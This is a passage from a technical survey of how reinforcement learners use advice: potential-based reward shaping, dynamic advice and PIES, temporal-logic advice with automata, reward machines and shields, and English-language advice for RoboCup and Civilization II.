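The same algebra works for look-ahead advice if the learner also adds the potential back when it picks the best next action for its updates. So the robot whose designer added 10 points to the starting value of every advised move was already taking look-ahead advice, without any extra rewards.

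Since the advice serves as first guesses, it can change the order in which the agent tries things and how soon it finds a good policy, but not the values its estimates converge to if it keeps trying every action in every state. When the estimates are stored in a table, Wiewiora recommends just setting their starting values. When states are continuous and there is no table, he thinks shaping may still be useful.

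The ideal first guess for Φ(s) is the value of s under the best policy. With this shaping, every state has a value of exactly 0 and every wrong move has a negative value, so the agent can spot a mistake without looking far ahead. A designer who knew the original values would not need to train the agent, so Ng and colleagues used estimates in their experiments.

One of their tasks was a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each move cost 1 and went in the intended direction 80% of the time, otherwise in a random one. They assumed about 0.8 squares of progress per move, so a square 10 steps from the goal got a potential of −10 / 0.8 = −12.5. In another task, the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal. There the potential was

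−t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5,

where t is the estimated length of the whole trip and n the number of flags collected so far. With two flags in hand, the agent has on average two and a half of the five legs left, so the potential is −t/2. Shaping sped up learning in these tasks, and in the plain grid it did so even when they halved the estimates.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem does not cover learning speed, and a bad potential can make learning far slower. Suppose the designer of the key-and-door robot believes that a strip of squares three deep around the door is a waste of time, and gives those squares a potential of −10. In effect, their Q-values start at −10. Until the robot first succeeds, everywhere else is worth 0, while a step into the strip looks worth 0.9 × (−10) = −9, so the robot enters only when it makes a random move. Unless it reaches the door on one of its first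 few visits, it learns the way out and prefers it, and then it needs three exploratory moves in a row in the right direction. At an exploration rate of 2.5%, that happens about once in 4 million tries, whereas a robot without advice would soon wander in.

Wiewiora states the general result that when Q-values start below their true values, the number of steps needed to first reach a goal can grow exponentially with the size of the task. When they start above and actions have deterministic outcomes, the number grows only polynomially. The agent soon visits an overrated state and corrects the estimate, but it seldom visits an underrated one. An advisor who is unsure of a state's value should therefore guess too high rather than too low.

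The theorem also does not help an agent that has settled on a tolerable policy to find the best one. With the potential of 60 for holding the key, the robot's best policy is still to walk straight to the unlocked door, but the potential leads it to fetch the key first. It then has as much trouble finding the direct route as the robot that received plain advice.

The guarantee fails if an episode ends in a state whose potential is not 0. The term γᴺΦ(s_N) then stays in the sum, and it depends on what the agent did. Grześ gives an example with two end states. The first gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the agent receives 1,000γ for entering the first and 100 + 10γ for entering the second, so it prefers the state with no reward at any discount factor above about 0.1.

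Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the last move, but he found that this only shifts the problem to the states just before the end. His solution is to set the potential to 0 wherever an episode stops, even if it stops because time has run out. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it. If someone shaped BreakAway by distance to the goal without this rule, an attacker standing near the goal when the ten seconds ran out would keep a bonus for it. Grześ also shows that with several learners, the leftover term can create a new equilibrium, a combination of policies in which no agent gains by changing its policy alone.

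His analysis also covers learners that build an explicit model of the task and plan with it. One of them, R-max, explores by assuming that anything it has not tried often enough leads to the highest possible value. Potentials on familiar states don't affect its plans, so even a very informative potential has no effect if it is 0 in the unfamiliar ones. Potentials of 0 or more that rank the unfamiliar states do help, because R-max then tries the promising ones first.

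### Turning any advice into a potential

People rarely think in potentials. Someone who wants an agent to cross a grid from the top left to the bottom right would more naturally give it a point for every move right or down. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) say a good method should accept any reward function as advice, leave the best policy unchanged and speed up learning when the advice is good.

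In 2015, Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed *dynamic potential-based advice*, which seemed to meet all three conditions. The agent learns the potential while it learns the task. It keeps a second table Φ(s, a), which it trains like a table of Q-values but on the negative of the advisor's reward R. It then applies the look-ahead formula with the table's current entries.

The minus sign gives the shaping reward the same sign as the advisor's reward, R. Once the second table has settled, each entry satisfies Φ(s, a) = −R(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) on average. Rearranging this shows that the shaping reward, γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), equals R(s, a) on average, so the agent receives the reward the advisor intended.

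This should raise suspicion, because a plain reward for progress is what made the bicycle go in circles. Harutyunyan and colleagues relied on the correction in look-ahead advice, which adds the potential back when the agent chooses an action. They argued that the correction is the potential's initial value, so the agent can skip it if the table starts at 0. Behboudian and colleagues, who include Harutyunyan, found that the correction should instead be the potential at the current time step, which moves away from 0 as soon as the agent starts learning it. The initial value is right only for the first state and action.

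The 2015 experiments could not reveal this because they used only good advice. Behboudian and colleagues repeated them on a 20-by-20 grid and on cart-pole, where the agent pushes a cart to keep the pole on it upright, and advised agents again learned faster. Then they built a two-by-two grid with a reward of 1 at the goal, a discount factor of 0.3 and an advisor who gave 1 point for every step away from the goal.

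An agent next to the goal can finish and earn 1. It can also step back for 1 point of advice, return for nothing, and repeat. Repeating this forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.3²) = 1.10. Once the potential has settled, following the bad advice is therefore worth more than finishing, even with this heavy discounting. In the experiments the agent did not converge to the best policy, and raising the initial exploration rate from 10% to 30% or 50% did not help.

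Adding the current potential to the Q-values when choosing an action restores the guarantee, and the corrected agent did learn the best policy despite the bad advice. But when the advisor rewarded steps towards the goal, the corrected agent learned more slowly than one without advice. The potential of a recommended action keeps falling during training, because it accumulates the negative of the advice. If the agent learned the action's Q-value when the potential was −0.5, and the potential has since dropped to −1, the correction subtracts more than the shaping rewards had added. This biases the agent against the recommended action.

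### Advice that stays outside the learned values

Behboudian and colleagues replaced the method with a simpler one, *policy invariant explicit shaping* (PIES). The agent learns its Q-values from the task's own rewards, with nothing added. It learns the advice table Φ separately, as before, and combines the two only when it picks an action, choosing the one with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a).

Since Φ accumulates the negative of the advice, subtracting it favours actions that lead to more advised moves in future. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. From then on, the agent is an ordinary Sarsa learner.

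In the two-by-two grid, PIES found the best policy with the bad advisor and learned slightly faster with the good one. The task is so easy that the agent without advice also learned it in very few episodes. Good advice helped more clearly on the larger grid and in cart-pole, where the corrected version of the older method did not speed up learning.

Part of this success comes from how Behboudian and colleagues chose C. They tried several values and kept the best for each advisor, so the bad advice was gone after 5 episodes (C = 5) and the good advice lasted for 50 (C = 50). In practice, a designer who knew the advice was bad would discard it. A later version of PIES decides how closely to follow the advice with a bandit algorithm, a method for learning which of several options gives the most reward.

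The guarantee comes from fading out the advice. As with the soccer learners' shrinking penalties, the agent still has to keep exploring afterwards to recover from bad advice. PIES adds a separation between the advice and the reward that the Q-values are supposed to predict. Bad advice still distorts which states the agent visits, but unlike RATLE, the agent has no inflated estimates to unlearn when the advice fades.

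### Potential-based shaping for deep agents in 2025 and 2026

The theorem concerns the task, so it still holds when the learner is a deep neural network. Wiewiora's equivalence does not carry over so easily, because nobody can set a network's starting values state by state, and each update also changes its estimates for other states. Shaping then changes the targets the network has to fit throughout training, and the theorem does not guarantee that training will reach the best policy.

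Researchers still use the exact form where they want the guarantee. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) studies agents that exploit a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. The agent is a small deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values. Because only 4 of the 25 cells affect the reward, random exploration found too little to learn from, so the designers added a potential. This cannot change which policy is best for the proxy, so it can neither create nor close a gap between the proxy and the true goal. If the original reward is mistaken, shaping helps the agent find the mistaken policy sooner.

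Whether shaping helps depends on the potential and the task. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) reviews the evidence, including a 2025 study in which agents that used their own value estimates as the potential learned better in some environments and worse in others. In maze experiments, Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt found in 2024 that a reward based on the shortest path to the goal worked better than one based on straight-line distance. With straight-line distance, an agent separated from a nearby goal by a wall is penalized for its first steps around the wall, because they take it farther from the goal.

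In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), a vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, supplies the potential instead of a person. The paper relies on the fact that the guarantee holds even if the model is wrong, as long as end states have a potential of 0. It also cites Devlin and Kudenko's 2012 result that the potential may change during training. Harutyunyan and colleagues built on that result, and their failure shows that one has to apply it carefully when the potential depends on actions.

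When the learner is a language model, researchers tend to use the shaping formula without the guarantee that it preserves the best policy. *PGPO* (2026) estimates potentials from statistics over groups of attempts at a multi-step task, and uses the differences between them to judge which steps deserve credit. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) trains a model to write proofs that a computer can check. It treats the shaping formula as a "normative model" of what feedback should look like, because the true value of a half-finished proof is unknown.

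*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), about agents that carry out tasks on websites, argues that exact shaping is rarely practical in such large environments because the true potentials are unknown. This is a reason to expect slow learning, but using any fixed function of the state as the potential still preserves the best policy. That guarantee is lost only when the extra reward is no longer a difference of potentials.

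*RECREG* (2026) shows that potential-based shaping can work poorly in practice, even in a gridworld. Its experiments derive potentials automatically from a reward machine, a finite-state machine that tracks progress through a task and determines the reward at each stage. With one learner, these potentials made training slightly unstable, and the agent settled on a suboptimal policy. With another, the agent collapsed to the safest possible behaviour and earned no reward. A second shaping scheme, based on cycles, improved both safety and performance for that learner.

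## Advice written in temporal logic

A potential function scores states one at a time, but much useful advice concerns the order of events. A robot's current square doesn't show whether it has followed the advice "get the key and then go to the door". *Advice-Based Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) expresses such advice in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language that Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about how programs behave over time. The learner uses the formula to decide what to explore first, and it can still find the best policy when the formula is bad.

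### Formulas about sequences

A formula in linear temporal logic (LTL) is true or false of a sequence of situations, such as the squares a robot passes through in a trial, rather than of a single situation as in ordinary logic. LTL formulas combine simple facts using "and", "or", "not" and four operators about time. One such fact is at(key), which holds whenever the robot is on the key's square. The designer supplies a *labelling function* that lists the facts that hold in each state.

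| Operator | When it is true | Example |
|---|---|---|
| next A | A holds one step later | `next at(door)` |
| eventually A | A holds now or at some later step | `eventually at(key)` |
| always A | A holds now and at every later step | `always not at(pothole)` |
| A until B | B holds at some point, and A holds at every step before that | `(not at(door)) until at(key)` |

"Always avoid potholes in the road" is the third example, with one "not at" for each pothole if there are several. For the key and the door, Toro Icarte and colleagues write

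`eventually (at(key) and next eventually at(door))`,

which means that at some point the robot is at the key and at some later point it is at the door. This formula doesn't forbid going to the door first. A robot that walks to the door, then to the key and then back to the door also satisfies it. An advisor who wants to rule out the wasted trip needs the formula in the last row of the table, and the English sentence "get the key and then go to the door" doesn't settle which of the two they meant.

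The rules in RATLE and in the soccer experiments named actions, such as moving east or shooting. An LTL formula can instead describe just the situations to reach or avoid and leave the moves to the learner. This is closer to McCarthy's preference for descriptions over commands, but it has the same difficulty of connecting a description such as "at the key" to an action such as moving north.

### Tracking progress with an automaton

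A program can translate any LTL formula into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that reads the current facts after each move and changes state accordingly. The automaton accepts exactly the sequences that satisfy the formula. The automaton for the key and door formula has three states.

| State | What has happened so far | What leads to the next state |
|---|---|---|
| u₀ | Nothing yet | at(key) |
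| u₁ | The robot has been at the key | at(door) |
| u₂ | The robot has been at the key and then at the door | (accepting state) |

On the 12-move route, the automaton stays in u₀ for three moves, reaches u₁ on the fourth and u₂ on the twelfth. (The automata in the paper can be in several states at once. A robot with the key counts as being in u₀ as well as u₁, since a later visit to the key could also start the sequence.)

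The automaton for the pothole advice has no transition for stepping into a pothole. After such a step, the robot can no longer satisfy "always" in that trial, so the automaton has reached a dead end. Toro Icarte and colleagues then return the automaton to its previous state, so the advice still applies to the next pothole even though the robot has broken it once.

### Steering exploration

The learner is a variant of R-max, which builds a model of its environment and overrates any action it has not tried often enough. In practice, R-max plans a route through the part of the environment it knows to the nearest such action. The advice changes only which of these actions the learner heads for.

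1. **Find what would count as progress.** The learner looks for transitions in the automaton that lead towards the accepting state. At the start of the trial, this is at(key). Once the robot has the key, reaching the door also counts.
2. **Estimate how far away it is.** The designer supplies a *background knowledge function*, which estimates how many more moves the robot needs to make a fact true if it takes a given action now. In the grid worlds, the estimate is the number of squares between the robot and the object, minus 1 if the action points towards the object and plus 1 if it does not. The key is four squares north of the starting corner, so moving north scores 3 and moving east scores 5. For "A and B" the learner takes the larger of the two estimates, and for "A or B" the smaller.
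3. **Mark the actions to avoid.** The same function predicts which actions would lead to a dead end, such as a step into a pothole.
4. **Choose a target.** The learner heads for the untried action with the lowest estimate among those it has not marked. If only marked actions are left, it heads for one of those.

With this advice, the key-and-door robot walks straight north on its first trial and picks up the key on the fourth move. The estimates can be wrong because they ignore walls, but a wrong estimate only makes the robot explore a less useful square first.

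The background knowledge operationalizes the advice, which Mostow's program attempted to do by rewriting it. Here a person has to write the background knowledge function in advance, which is easy for distance on a grid. Toro Icarte and colleagues thought that a reasonable function would be easy to write or learn in many applications, but they tested only grids.

### Why bad advice cannot win in the end

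Suppose the door is unlocked, so the advice to fetch the key is useless. In the earlier cases, the robot could keep fetching it almost indefinitely, because it needed four lucky exploratory moves in a row to discover the direct route. With R-max, the robot finds that route without relying on luck. It has 50 states and four moves in each, so there are at most 200 combinations to try, and one try of each is enough if every move always has the same result. Each trial covers at least one new combination, so after at most 200 trials the robot has tried every combination it can reach, including the step through the door without the key. It then computes the best policy from its model, without using the advice.

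This is essentially the proof that Toro Icarte and colleagues give for worlds without chance. Whatever the advice, the learner keeps seeking out untried actions until none are left, so the advice can only change the order in which it tries them. For worlds where actions can fail, *Using Advice in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a 2017 version of the work, claimed a guarantee of a near-optimal policy. In the 2018 paper, Toro Icarte and colleagues say only that they expect this result, and they call for further investigation.

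The drawback of the guarantee is that the learner tries everything. A robot advised to avoid holes leaves them until last, but with enough training it will step into every hole it can reach.

### Results with complete, partial and bad advice

The main test used a room of 25 by 50 squares with a key, a locked door and nails on the floor. The learner lost 1 point for each move and 10 for each step onto a nail, and earned 1,000 for reaching the door with the key. Toro Icarte and colleagues measured the learner's current best policy every 100 training steps and reported the median of 20 runs.

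The learner found a good policy early when advised to get the key, go to the door and avoid nails. Less complete advice gave worse early results. With only "get the key and then go to the door", the robot soon took the shortest route that satisfied the formula, but this route crossed nails, and its policy improved slowly from there. R-max without advice did poorly at first but reached the best policy sooner than learners with this advice or with "get the key" alone. It explored nearby squares thoroughly, while those learners rushed to the key and the door and had to explore the rest of the map later.

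They also gave deliberately harmful advice, to go to every nail. The robot performed poorly at first but recovered. This test is stricter than it looks, because the robot could follow the advice and lost points each time it reached a nail. However, it lost those points immediately, which makes this kind of mistake easy to detect. In the 2017 version, the misleading advice instead sent the agent far from any good route, with comparable results.

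The harder test used ten random maps, each with a row of four rooms, each 25 by 25 squares. About a third of the squares held a nail, a wall or a hole, and falling into a hole lost the learner 1,000 points and ended the trial. Each room also had a key and three cookies, worth 10 points each. Without advice, the learner never reached the last door in 50,000 steps. Telling it to get each key and then go to a door didn't help, because it kept falling into holes on the way. Advice to avoid nails and holes helped, and adding the advice about keys and doors gave the best results.

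The guarantee has little bearing on these maps. The state has to include which of the 12 cookies are left, which alone makes 4,096 combinations. With about 1,900 squares to act on and four moves in each, the learner would have roughly 30 million combinations of state and move to try, but it had only 50,000 steps. The experiment does not show that an agent with bad advice would have recovered in any practical amount of time.

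In a 2018 talk, Toro Icarte and colleagues also described tests with a different learner, MBIE-EB, in a version of the nail room where moves failed 20% of the time. MBIE-EB gives every action a bonus that shrinks as the learner repeats it. A weight α mixes the advice into its starting Q-values, and the learner again benefited from good advice and recovered from the advice to visit every nail. The mixing also changes the rewards during training. With α = 0.5, the learner loses 5.5 points for stepping on a nail instead of 10, but still loses 1 for an ordinary move, so it will cross a nail to save five moves even though the longer route scores higher under the real rewards.

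### When the formula is the task

Many systems use temporal logic to define the task itself, and the agent learns whichever behaviour is most likely to make the formula true. A wrong formula lengthens training when it is used as advice, but when it defines the task, the agent learns the wrong behaviour. More training only makes the agent better at that behaviour, because it has no other measure of success.

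If the robot's task is "key, then door" and the door is unlocked, the robot will fetch the useless key in every trial, and it will have learned its task correctly. Even sound advice can do harm if an agent treats it as the whole task. In the nail room, an agent that treated "get the key and then go to the door" this way would never learn to avoid the nails.

*Reward machines* are automata that specify a task's rewards by giving a reward at each transition. Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced them in 2018, and *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes them as the most prominent way of using automata for rewards that depend on the past. *Advice-Guided Reinforcement Learning in a non-Markovian Environment* (Neider, Gaglione and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an office where the agent must visit locations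 b, d and c in that order. The agent receives a reward of 100 for reaching c at the end, −50 for reaching it too early, and −10 for every visit to location g.

The agent's position does not show whether it has already been to b, so the same move in the same place can earn 100 or −50, and Q-learning with a single table of Q-values would average the two. The reward machine avoids this by letting the learner keep a separate table for each machine state. For the key-and-door robot, combining the 25 squares with the two machine states (without the key and with it) recovers the robot's original 50 states. The machine also gives the reward that each move would have earned in every machine state, so the learner can update all of its tables after one move.

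An agent with a reward machine can learn any behaviour, but it has to take the rewards as given. If the designer's machine gives a reward only after the robot visits the key, the robot cannot discover that the visit is unnecessary.

### Shields

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses linear temporal logic (LTL) to write rules the agent must never break. A program called a shield sits between the agent and its environment. It either gives the agent a list of safe actions before each move, or lets the agent choose and replaces any unsafe choice. Within those limits, the agent pursues its ordinary reward.

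One of their examples is a tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Each second, between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out whether it is open or closed. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of inflow at 2 litres a second, with nothing flowing out, would bring the tank to 100. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because three seconds without inflow could drain 3 litres.

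To find these limits, an algorithm treats the problem as a game between the controller and its surroundings. It finds the situations from which the surroundings could force a violation whatever the controller does, then blocks every action that might lead there and no others. The shield therefore interferes as little as its information allows. The algorithm needs a rough model of the world, for example the largest possible inflow, but not the details the learner has to discover, such as how much energy the heater uses at each level.

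Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on this tank, two grid worlds, a simulated car and the submarine game Seaquest. The car without a shield was still crashing into walls at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. In Seaquest, the shield prevented every violation of the two rules without changing performance. The shielded learners reached the best policy sooner in the water tank. In the larger grid, though, only one version of the shielded learner found the shortest path. That version could rank three actions instead of submitting just one, and it received no penalty when the shield overruled it.

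A correct shield prevents even the first fall into a hole, whereas advice to avoid holes only delays the falls. But a shield always enforces its rules, so a wrong rule permanently blocks good actions, as the hard constraint on the doorway did. If the model wrongly rules out an observation that then occurs, the shield stops blocking actions altogether, because the construction counts any such observation as a win for the controller.

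### Advice about the rewards

AdvisoRL, a learner by Neider and colleagues, starts without a reward machine and tries to infer one from the rewards it receives, guided by the user's advice. The advice is an automaton that accepts sequences of events that might earn a positive reward and rejects those that can't. The user doesn't have to know the size of the reward, or even the whole sequence that earns it.

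The learner works with the smallest reward machine that fits both its experience and the advice. A solver for logical formulas tries machines with one state, then two, and so on until one fits. The learner then trains its Q-values with that machine. If a trial produces rewards that the machine did not predict, the learner stores the trial and looks for a new machine. If the trial contradicts a piece of advice, the learner discards that advice.

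In an office task with four steps (visit b, then d, then b again, then g), Neider and colleagues gave the learner more and more of the correct sequence as advice. The table shows the results over 30 runs.

| Advice | Training steps to the best policy (median) | Time spent finding machines (median) | Machines found (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 454,500 | 149 seconds | 6.1 |
| b | 307,500 | 13.9 seconds | 5.0 |
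| b, d | 189,000 | 1.7 seconds | 3.2 |
| b, d, b | 144,000 | 0.7 seconds | 2.3 |
| b, d, b, g | 142,500 | 0.5 seconds | 2.0 |

The first step alone cut training by a third. The last row contains the complete order of events, so its 142,500 steps are roughly the number needed to learn to walk around the office. True statements varied in how much they helped. Advice that mentioned only the final location g still reduced the training steps but increased the time spent finding machines.

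In one simulated task, a taxi had to pick up a passenger at A and drop them off at B, and the learner never reached the best reward without advice. The smallest machine that explained the rewards had only two states. It gave a reward and moved from the first state to the second when the passenger was standing at B. This was correct but useless, because the machine did not record whether the passenger was in the taxi. Advice that location A must have been empty before any reward forced the machine to add a state for "passenger picked up", and the learner then succeeded.

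AdvisoRL converges to the best policy with probability 1 if the trials are long enough, even if the advice is wrong. Neider and colleagues also report that it quickly discarded incorrect advice, but give no figures for this.

The advice is easier to refute than in the earlier cases because it is about rewards, not where the agent should go. Suppose the advice is that only sequences with the key earn a reward, but the door is unlocked. At first, the robot wanders at random, with or without the advice. It is equally likely to reach the key or the door first, because the room is symmetric and both are the same distance from the starting corner. The first time it reaches the door without the key, it earns 100 points, which contradicts the advice, so the learner drops it. The advice could last much longer in a large building, where the robot might learn the route via the key long before it came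 across the door.

### Formulas for deep agents

Tables of Q-values don't work for a robot with continuous sensors, so later work combined automata with neural networks. This is easy with a reward machine, because the learner can either replace each table with a network or feed the machine's state to a single network as an extra input.

A network can also receive the formula itself. *LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) trains one policy on many formulas so that it can attempt new ones without further training. After each event, a procedure called progression rewrites the formula to include only what remains to be done. Once the robot has the key, for example, "eventually the key and then the door" becomes "eventually the door", so the network doesn't need to remember the past. *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2025) works from the automaton instead. It extracts the sequences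 of events that would satisfy the formula, together with the events to avoid at each stage, and trains the policy to follow such sequences. This also covers tasks that never end, such as alternating between two places forever.

In both systems the formula is an instruction, and the agent has no separate reward from which it could learn that the instruction is bad. The systems resemble advice-taking in how a person communicates with the agent, but they also resemble programming because the agent can't reject the formula.

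Specifying the task as a formula brings back the problem of sparse rewards, since the agent earns nothing until it has satisfied the formula or made substantial progress. Bagatella, Krause and Martius (2024), in *Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic*, derive extra rewards from the formula's automaton. In their example, a farming robot must repeatedly visit field a and then field c without ever entering field b. The learner initially assumes that the robot can move between neighbouring automaton states in a single step, and calculates each state's value on that basis.

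Suppose completing a round is worth v, entering field b is worth 0, and the learner assumes that staying in the same state, advancing and entering b are equally likely. The value of having visited a is then a third of itself plus a third of v, which works out to v/2. By the same reasoning, the starting state is worth v/4. The learner uses these values as a potential function, so the robot earns v/4 as soon as it reaches field a. As the robot gains experience, the learner replaces the assumed probabilities with more realistic ones. The shaping theorem carries over to policies that keep completing rounds. But the potential changes only when the automaton changes state, so it doesn't help the robot find field a.

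Kantaros and Wang (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Objectives*, change how the agent explores and keep the rewards the same. They count how many transitions separate each automaton state from an accepting one. When the agent explores, it sometimes moves at random and sometimes takes the action that, according to its learned model of the world, should bring it closer to the next automaton transition. In their comparisons, agents learned faster this way than with random exploration or two other common strategies, and the advantage was larger in larger worlds and more complex tasks.

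Kantaros and Wang's system uses a formula in both ways. An error in the task is permanent because the task is fixed, but an error in the map only slows learning, since the map affects only where the agent explores. They stress that the quality of the final policy does not depend on the map.

### Unreliable events and tasks without a deadline

All these methods need someone to define facts such as at(key), and they need a program that detects those facts. *Learning Symbolic Representations for Reinforcement Learning of Non-Markovian Behavior* (2023) tries to remove the need to define facts by having the learner discover useful ones itself, and reports much faster learning than standard methods in simple domains.

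Detecting events correctly is harder outside a simulator. Suppose that on 1% of moves a camera wrongly reports that the robot has the key. After 100 moves, the chance of at least one false report is 63%, and a single one moves the automaton to u₁ for the rest of the trial. If the formula is advice, the robot wastes some moves by going to the door too early, but if it is the task, the robot earns its reward for arriving without the key and may even learn to linger where the camera makes mistakes. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li and colleagues, 2024) has the agent infer the machine's true state, and shows that simpler ways of handling uncertain detections can fail. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, deal with a different kind of noise, where the agent detects events correctly but the size of the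 reward varies at random.

Even with perfect detection, formulas that have no deadline are a problem. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2022) proves that a learner can guarantee a nearly optimal policy after a finite number of samples only if the formula can always be judged true or false within a fixed number of steps. "Reach the key within 20 moves" meets this condition, but "eventually reach the key" does not.

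To see why, imagine a robot that has to enter one of two rooms, which then locks behind it. Each room has a button it can press forever, and its task is to make a light come on eventually. In one room, each press has a one-in-a-billion chance of turning on the light, so the light will certainly come on eventually. In the other, the button does nothing. After a million practice presses in each room, the robot has almost certainly seen no light in either, so it can only guess. If it guesses wrong, its chance of success is 0 instead of 1. More practice doesn't solve this, because the chance per press could always be smaller.

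Discounting removes the problem by changing the task. With a discount factor of 0.9, a light that takes a billion presses is worth practically nothing, so either room is nearly optimal. Learners that use LTL as a task specification often maximize a discounted substitute, which may not favour the same policy as the formula. An advised learner maximizes the task's own reward, so it doesn't need the substitute, and its objective doesn't depend on whether the formula ever comes true.

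## Advice in English before large language models

An advisor who writes in temporal logic has to learn the notation first. Several groups tried to let people advise a learner in ordinary English instead, which requires the program to link the words to what the agent senses and does, a step called grounding. Before large language models, each program had to do most of the grounding from scratch.

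### Translating English into a coach's language

In 2004, Kuhlmann and colleagues planned to have a parser translate English into CLang, a formal language that RoboCup's simulated coaches use to instruct their teams. A reinforcement learner would then use the CLang rules as advice while playing KeepAway, a game in which one team tries to hold on to the ball.

To train the parser, they took 500 CLang statements that teams had written for a 2003 coaching competition and wrote an English version of each. From these pairs, a program learned rules for rewriting phrases. This is how such rules translate "If player 2 has the ball, player 2 should pass to player 10", starting with the smallest phrases:

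| English | CLang |
|---|---|
| player 2 has the ball | `(bowner our {2})` |
| pass to player 10 | `(pass {10})` |
| player 2 should pass to player 10 | `(do our {2} (pass {10}))` |
| The whole sentence | `((bowner our {2}) (do our {2} (pass {10})))` |

The parser got about a third of the sentences it had not seen in training completely right, and most of the others mostly right. A mostly right translation can still be harmful, because the CLang for "No one pass to the goalie" differs from the opposite instruction by one word, `dont` instead of `do`.

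They tested the learner separately, with four rules that they wrote directly in CLang after watching the players train. An *advice unit* checks each rule against the current situation. If a rule applies, the unit adds 2 to the learner's estimated value of the action the rule recommends, or subtracts 2 if the rule advises against the action. The learner uses the totals both to choose actions and to learn.

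The experiments compared five training runs with each rule to five runs without advice. The two most useful rules were to hold the ball when no opponent was within 8 metres, and to pass to a teammate in a different quarter of the field if no opponent was there. Players given either rule kept the ball longer but did not learn faster. A rule about passing along open lanes helped less, and a rule against passing along the edges made no consistent difference.

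Combining rules typically worked less well than using a single rule, though still better than using none. Kuhlmann and colleagues suspected that rules cancelled each other out. If one rule favours holding and another favours passing, both actions gain 2 and the choice is the same as without advice.

Training can offset a bad rule. If a pass is really worth 10 and a rule adds 2, training moves the learner's own estimate to 8 so that the total is right. The offset is complete only if the learner can recognise the situations the rule covers. Its 13 inputs are distances and angles that stay the same when the whole formation turns around the centre of the field. Turning the formation can move a player into a different quarter, however, so the learner cannot exactly cancel a bad rule about quarters.

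No KeepAway player acted on advice parsed from English, so the experiments don't show how the parser's mistakes would have affected the learner. All four rules were also sensible, so they didn't test how well the learner could recover from bad advice.

### Learning which sentences of a manual matter

Branavan, Silver and Barzilay (2014), in *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework*, built a player for the strategy game Civilization II that, unlike the previous system, uses text without translating it in full. The text is the game's official manual. Many of its 2,083 sentences are useless for choosing a move, such as "You can rename the city if you like". Nobody told the player which sentences were useful or what the words meant, so it had to learn both from the results of its games.

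Each side in Civilization II builds cities, develops technologies and commands units such as settlers and archers. A player has about 18 units at a time, each with about 15 possible actions, so there are roughly 10²¹ combinations of actions per turn. The program simplifies this by choosing each unit's action separately.

It chooses each move by *Monte-Carlo search*, which means trying out moves in simulated games. On every turn it plays 500 simulated games of 20 steps each from the current position and scores each one by the ratio of its own game score to the opponent's. It then makes the move with the best average result. A neural network picks most of the moves in the simulations by estimating a Q-value for each candidate action in three steps.

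1. **Pick a sentence.** The network gives every sentence in the manual a probability of being relevant to the current state and action, and draws one.
2. **Label the words.** It marks each word in the sentence as describing an action, describing a state or being background.
3. **Estimate the value.** It adds up weights for features that combine the game with the labelled words. One such feature is "the action is *irrigate* and the sentence has the action word 'irrigate'".

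After each simulated game, the network compares its estimate with the score and adjusts the weights behind all three steps. Suppose a settler stands on the plains near a city and the network has picked a sentence about using settlers to irrigate land. The feature above applies to irrigating but not to founding a new city. If the simulated games with irrigation end in higher scores, the feature's weight goes up, and the network also gets better at picking sentences that lead to accurate estimates.

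The table shows how often each version beat the game's built-in opponent. The first column covers 200 games for each version and counts only wins within 100 steps. The second covers 100 full-length games.

| Version | Won within 100 steps | Won in full-length games |
|---|---|---|
| No text, simple formula | 17.3% | 24.8% |
| No text, neural network | 26.1% | 31.5% |
| Manual with its words shuffled | 40.3% | |
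| Manual, without step 2 | 46.7% | |
| Manual, all three steps | 53.7% | 65.4% |

(Branavan and colleagues had published higher figures for full-length games in 2011. They later found that a bug made the game crash more often when the player was losing, which had raised the win rates of all versions.)

The most informative control is the shuffled manual, which keeps the network size and the words the same but turns the sentences into nonsense. The real manual beat it by 13 points, which Branavan and colleagues take as confirmation that the information in the text matters. The shuffled manual also beat the best version without text by 14 points. Part of that gain could come from the larger network, and part from words such as "irrigate", which can match the names of actions in the game even in a nonsense sentence. So the manual's content contributed at least 13 points, and perhaps up to about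 28.

A second control tested only the choice of sentences, by mixing the manual with an equal number of sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The network picked a sentence from the manual 71.8% of the time overall (chance would give 50%) and 94.2% of the time in the first 25 steps. The drop makes sense because the manual is for beginners and covers little of the later game. A player that had the text for only the first 50 steps won 53.3% of its games, about as many as a player that had it throughout.

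Only about 3% of the words in the manual match a label in the game. These matches gave the network a starting point, but it still won 49.0% of its games without them, so it learned most of its links between words and the game from the results of play.

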